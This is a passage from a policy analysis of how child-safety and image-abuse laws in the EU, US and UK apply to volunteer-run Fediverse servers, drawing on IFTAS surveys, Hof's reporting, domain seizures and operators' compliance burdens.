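Hof argues that the rule assumes a single company. If a regulator writes to Instagram about it, three things hold: the letter has an address to go to, the recipient can make the change, and the change hides the posts everywhere. On the Fediverse:

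- The regulator would have to write to tens of thousands of servers, many of whose operators are hard to identify.
- An operator controls her server but not the software's design or the apps people use to read it.
- Even if she restricts a teenager's posts to accepted followers, the followers' servers receive copies, and other people run those servers.

Hof adds that servers can't yet use the certified age checks and that the proposal forbids them to tell each other which accounts belong to children. Hof's argument is strongest on the copies held by remote servers. A remote server could respect the restriction, as Mastodon servers normally do with followers-only posts, but the home server can't guarantee that it will. Identifying operators is a more ordinary problem, which Hof accepts regulators could solve with time and money.

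In its response of 30 November, IFTAS (2026) takes no position on age limits and asks for three changes:

- a permanent exemption for registered non-profits below the small-enterprise threshold
- an exemption for volunteer-run community services
- protection for developers of open-source software from liability for what other people do with it

IFTAS argues that an "enterprise" in EU law must engage in economic activity, and reports that 64.8% of the services in its 2026 survey are informal projects with no legal entity. The exemption it requests for registered non-profits would therefore exclude nearly two-thirds of these services, so most volunteers would depend on the second exemption, which relies partly on each country's definition of a non-profit association.

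The Commission can reasonably reply that a child can be harmed as easily on a server with no legal entity as on one run by a company or other legal entity. But requiring certified age checks would do little about an operator who welcomes abuse imagery, because that operator would ignore the requirement. Criminal law would still apply under the exemptions IFTAS wants.

According to Hof (2026) in *Fediverse Report*, Mastodon, Bonfire, Pixelfed and other groups signed a joint statement that goes further than IFTAS does. It asks legislators to remove several rules, including the requirement that app stores age-rate every app. IFTAS would rather leave age restrictions to app stores and phones, because a few well-funded companies can apply them once for everybody.

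### Copies that nobody on the server uploaded

If Ana posts the known photograph on A, the administrators of B, C and D end up storing it without doing anything. Federal law on possessing and distributing CSAM generally requires knowledge, so an American administrator who doesn't know the file is there hasn't committed the crime. She loses that defence once a report reaches her.

The American reporting duty seems to cover these copies. Under the statute, a report may include when and how a customer "uploaded, transmitted, or received" the material. When C downloads Ana's post for a follower on C, that follower has received it in the ordinary sense. Section 230 won't help an administrator who knowingly keeps the file, because it doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal law.

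EU law separates two kinds of storage that are hard to tell apart on the Fediverse:

- **Caching** is automatic, temporary storage that makes it more efficient to pass information on. The operator isn't liable for it if, among other conditions, she removes a file promptly on learning that the source has taken it down.
- **Hosting** is storage at a user's request. The operator isn't liable if she doesn't know the file is illegal and removes it promptly once she does.

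A server that clears remote media every week and obeys Delete messages looks like a cache. Mastodon keeps remote files indefinitely by default, which is hard to describe as temporary storage. Hosting fits a server with that default better, though not perfectly, because Ana isn't a user of C and C's follower didn't ask for that particular file. Either way, an administrator who ignores Delete messages weakens her legal position, so ActivityPub's "SHOULD", though only a recommendation, has some legal weight in Europe.

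The Online Safety Act covers content that a service's users create, upload or share on it. When Ben boosts Ana's picture, he shares it on B, so the Act fairly clearly covers that copy. It is less certain that the Act covers a picture B fetched only because Ben follows Ana. This gap is of little help to an administrator, because British criminal law on possessing the image applies anyway.

### Uploads meant to get a server investigated

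People have used these laws against server operators by uploading CSAM and then reporting the server to the police. IFTAS knows of several such cases. It writes that they led to "a significant amount of legal issues" and compares them to swatting, in which a false emergency call sends armed police to a victim's home. In the worst case it describes, the server goes offline and its administrator faces criminal charges.

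Suppose a stranger opens an account on C late on a Saturday, posts the known photograph, and sends the link to the police and to C's hosting company. C's administrator is asleep and has broken no law, since she doesn't know about the file. But the hosting company may switch off her machine before asking any questions, and investigators may want to copy or seize it. Three hundred people could lose their accounts because of a post none of them saw.

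The operator's best protection is a record of what happened. If the logs show that the uploading account was an hour old and that she reported the image to NCMEC as soon as she woke up, she has good evidence that she was a victim of the upload. Deleting the file would destroy part of that evidence. Approving new accounts by hand makes the attack harder, and several servers that Spencer-Smith and Tomaz studied restricted sign-ups after 2022 for other reasons. Checking uploads against a hash database would block the photograph before anyone could link to it.

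IFTAS doesn't say how many cases it knows of or whether prosecutors charged anyone, so it's unclear how common the attack is. The risk is still a good reason to give volunteers access to hash checks, since those without it are the easiest targets. IFTAS also recommends Pathways, the Tech Coalition's programme for small services, partly because joining shows good faith.

### Hosts, registries, app stores and payment firms

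Servers are independent of each other but rely on many of the same companies:

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Switch off the machine and everything on it | Remove copies on servers hosted elsewhere |
| Domain registry | Make the address stop working | Delete the files |
| App store | Remove an app | Remove a server, which people can still reach with a browser |
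| Payment firm | Cut off sales or donations | Affect a site that needs no money |
| Maker of an image generator | Refuse to make new abuse images | Recall a model that people have already downloaded |

Hosting companies have the most direct power over a single server. In IFTAS's 2026 survey, 33.5% of services were hosted in Germany and 12.7% in France, so authorities in those two countries could reach nearly half of them. IFTAS suggests that companies hosting many Fediverse servers scan for known CSAM themselves. One set of agreements would then cover hundreds of volunteers, but it would also give those companies more power. Spencer-Smith and Tomaz see the same tension in hosting and in shared moderation tools, where formally independent servers depend on a few central suppliers.

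In the November 2026 seizure of a Mastodon server's domain, the registry's lock kept the operator from taking the address back.

App stores are a poor tool against one bad server because an app usually connects to any server the user chooses. A store could press developers to block particular domains, as some developers did voluntarily with Gab. Two cases in Hof's November issue, neither about abuse imagery, show the damage store rules can do to apps. Fedilab's developers removed it from Google Play over Google's policy on verifying developers, and a couple of thousand monthly users still had to be moved off the old version. Subway Tooter's maintainer was considering ending the app because of European and Google rules on public disclosure.

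Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to withdraw from a service that won't comply. Cutting off payments would achieve little against a Mastodon server funded by its owner, but much more against a site that charges for images.

### The June 2026 seizures

In June 2026 American authorities seized two domains used to publish hundreds of thousands of fabricated sexual images and videos of women, including politicians, journalists, athletes and entertainers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, this was the first domain seizure for violations of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Prosecutors refer to a single website, so the two domains may have led to the same collection.

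The case began when Italian police told American investigators about the site. The Americans developed evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime. French police then ran their own investigation, arrested someone in Nice on 10 June and seized cryptocurrency. A federal judge in the United States had found probable cause to believe that the domains were being used to commit crimes under the Act. Probable cause is enough for a seizure but falls far short of the proof needed for a conviction.

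The arrest probably matters more than the domains, since an operator who stays free can reopen the site at another address. In this case, three countries cooperated against one site with an identifiable suspect. It's hard to imagine them making the same effort over Ruth's picture, which is on forty servers and doesn't show anyone famous.

The warrant also relied on the Act's criminal provision, not its 48-hour removal rule, so prosecutors didn't need a removal request from any of the women. The same approach could help in a Fediverse case where the operator published the images herself. It would not work well against an administrator whose server fetched copies automatically, because the crime requires her to have published them knowingly.

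### Laws on the tools that make the images

Laws against image generators are meant to stop abuse images before they reach any server. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban tools for making fake nudes of adults, in addition to its ban on AI models designed to generate child sexual abuse material. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not ban the tools, so American authorities have used other means against them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites in August 2024, and the FTC used the removal duty to pressure 12 companies in its May 2026 warnings.

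These measures work much better against a commercial service with customers and a payment account than against an open model on somebody's own computer. A ban on distributing such models can still make them harder to find, and it gives police a charge to bring even when they can't show who made a particular image.

### Does the law supply the missing enforcement or close small servers?

People who favour legal pressure can point to results that no Fediverse administrator could have achieved. The Mastodon server seized in November was widely blocked but stayed online until the FBI acted. Ofcom's 2025 investigations of file-sharing services over CSAM led two of them to introduce hash matching and several others to block visitors from Britain.

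Blocking access from Britain is an ambiguous success because it keeps the material from people there who don't go out of their way to reach it, but leaves the files up for everybody else. Hash matching is clearly better for a child in a known photograph.

Authorities had also already identified the targets in these cases. Much of the daily burden falls on administrators who publish their names, answer letters and want to comply. Operators who use false names can ignore a required risk assessment as easily as they ignore a Delete message, so more paperwork does little about the worst servers.

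The case that compliance costs too much rests mainly on IFTAS's survey report of October 2026, which Hof's *Fediverse Report* (2026) for that month summarizes. More than 400 servers took part, hosting about a third of all known Fediverse accounts. Among those that gave figures:

- 65% lose money every month, and together they have monthly costs of €85,000 against €37,000 in revenue.
- 58% of servers with more than ten accounts have entirely voluntary moderation teams.
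- 27% of respondents had felt close to burnout in the past year because of their community responsibilities, and another 14% had burned out.

The annual shortfall is about €576,000, roughly the maximum US fine for one failure to report. In IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026), income of $13,933 a month covered about 65% of fixed costs, compared with 44% of costs in 2026. The surveys covered different groups of servers, so finances may not have worsened that much.

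None of this shows that the law caused the deficits or the burnout. Hosting bills and spam would exist without regulation, and respondents named spam campaigns and AI agents as their main challenges. But the legal work falls on people who are already doing too much. IFTAS found that more than half of its 2025 respondents moderated alone or in a very small team, and its *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026) reports that 45% of administrators had three or more major jobs at once. Operators in 2025 also reported legal problems, including CSAM incidents and FBI requests.

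There is less evidence of actual closures. In December 2024 the operator of a London cycling forum, who also hosted about 300 other small communities, announced that all of them would close before the Online Safety Act's duties began, citing the risk of personal liability. Ofcom hadn't yet enforced those duties, so this shows only what the operator feared. In August 2025 Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi because of a state law on age checks, even though it has paid staff. IFTAS predicts that the KIDS Act would force community servers in the EU to close or break the law. IFTAS speaks for operators, so its forecast isn't neutral, but the requirement for certified checks makes it plausible.

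It is also uncertain whether people would move to bigger servers. Mastodon.social held 20.4% of Mastodon's registered users in February 2024, according to Spencer-Smith and Tomaz. IFTAS's 2025 survey found growing consolidation among large services, but its summary doesn't attribute this to regulation. Some users of a server that closed would probably go back to Instagram or X. Larger services are more likely to scan for known images, so moving to them could reduce the circulation of CSAM, but it could also weaken the independence that brought people to the Fediverse.

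The two views seem to be about different kinds of duty. The American reporting law adds little work for a well-run small server. At the match rate in IFTAS's pilot, a server with 300 active users would find between one and two known abuse images a year, even if it checked every file. Reporting them takes a few hours and may help police to find a child. The British risk assessment takes more time, but operators do most of that work only once. Certified age checks for every account would be a permanent expense for operators, who mostly run their servers at a loss, and would do almost nothing to find or remove abuse images.

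Operators' requests support this distinction. IFTAS reports that operators in the 2026 survey ranked template legal policies first and regulatory guidance second among the resources they wanted. Hof reports that 67% wanted to give trusted people from other servers some moderator access, which would also let someone else respond to an illegal image when the operator is unavailable. Mastodon has early plans to offer legal advice to other servers' administrators.
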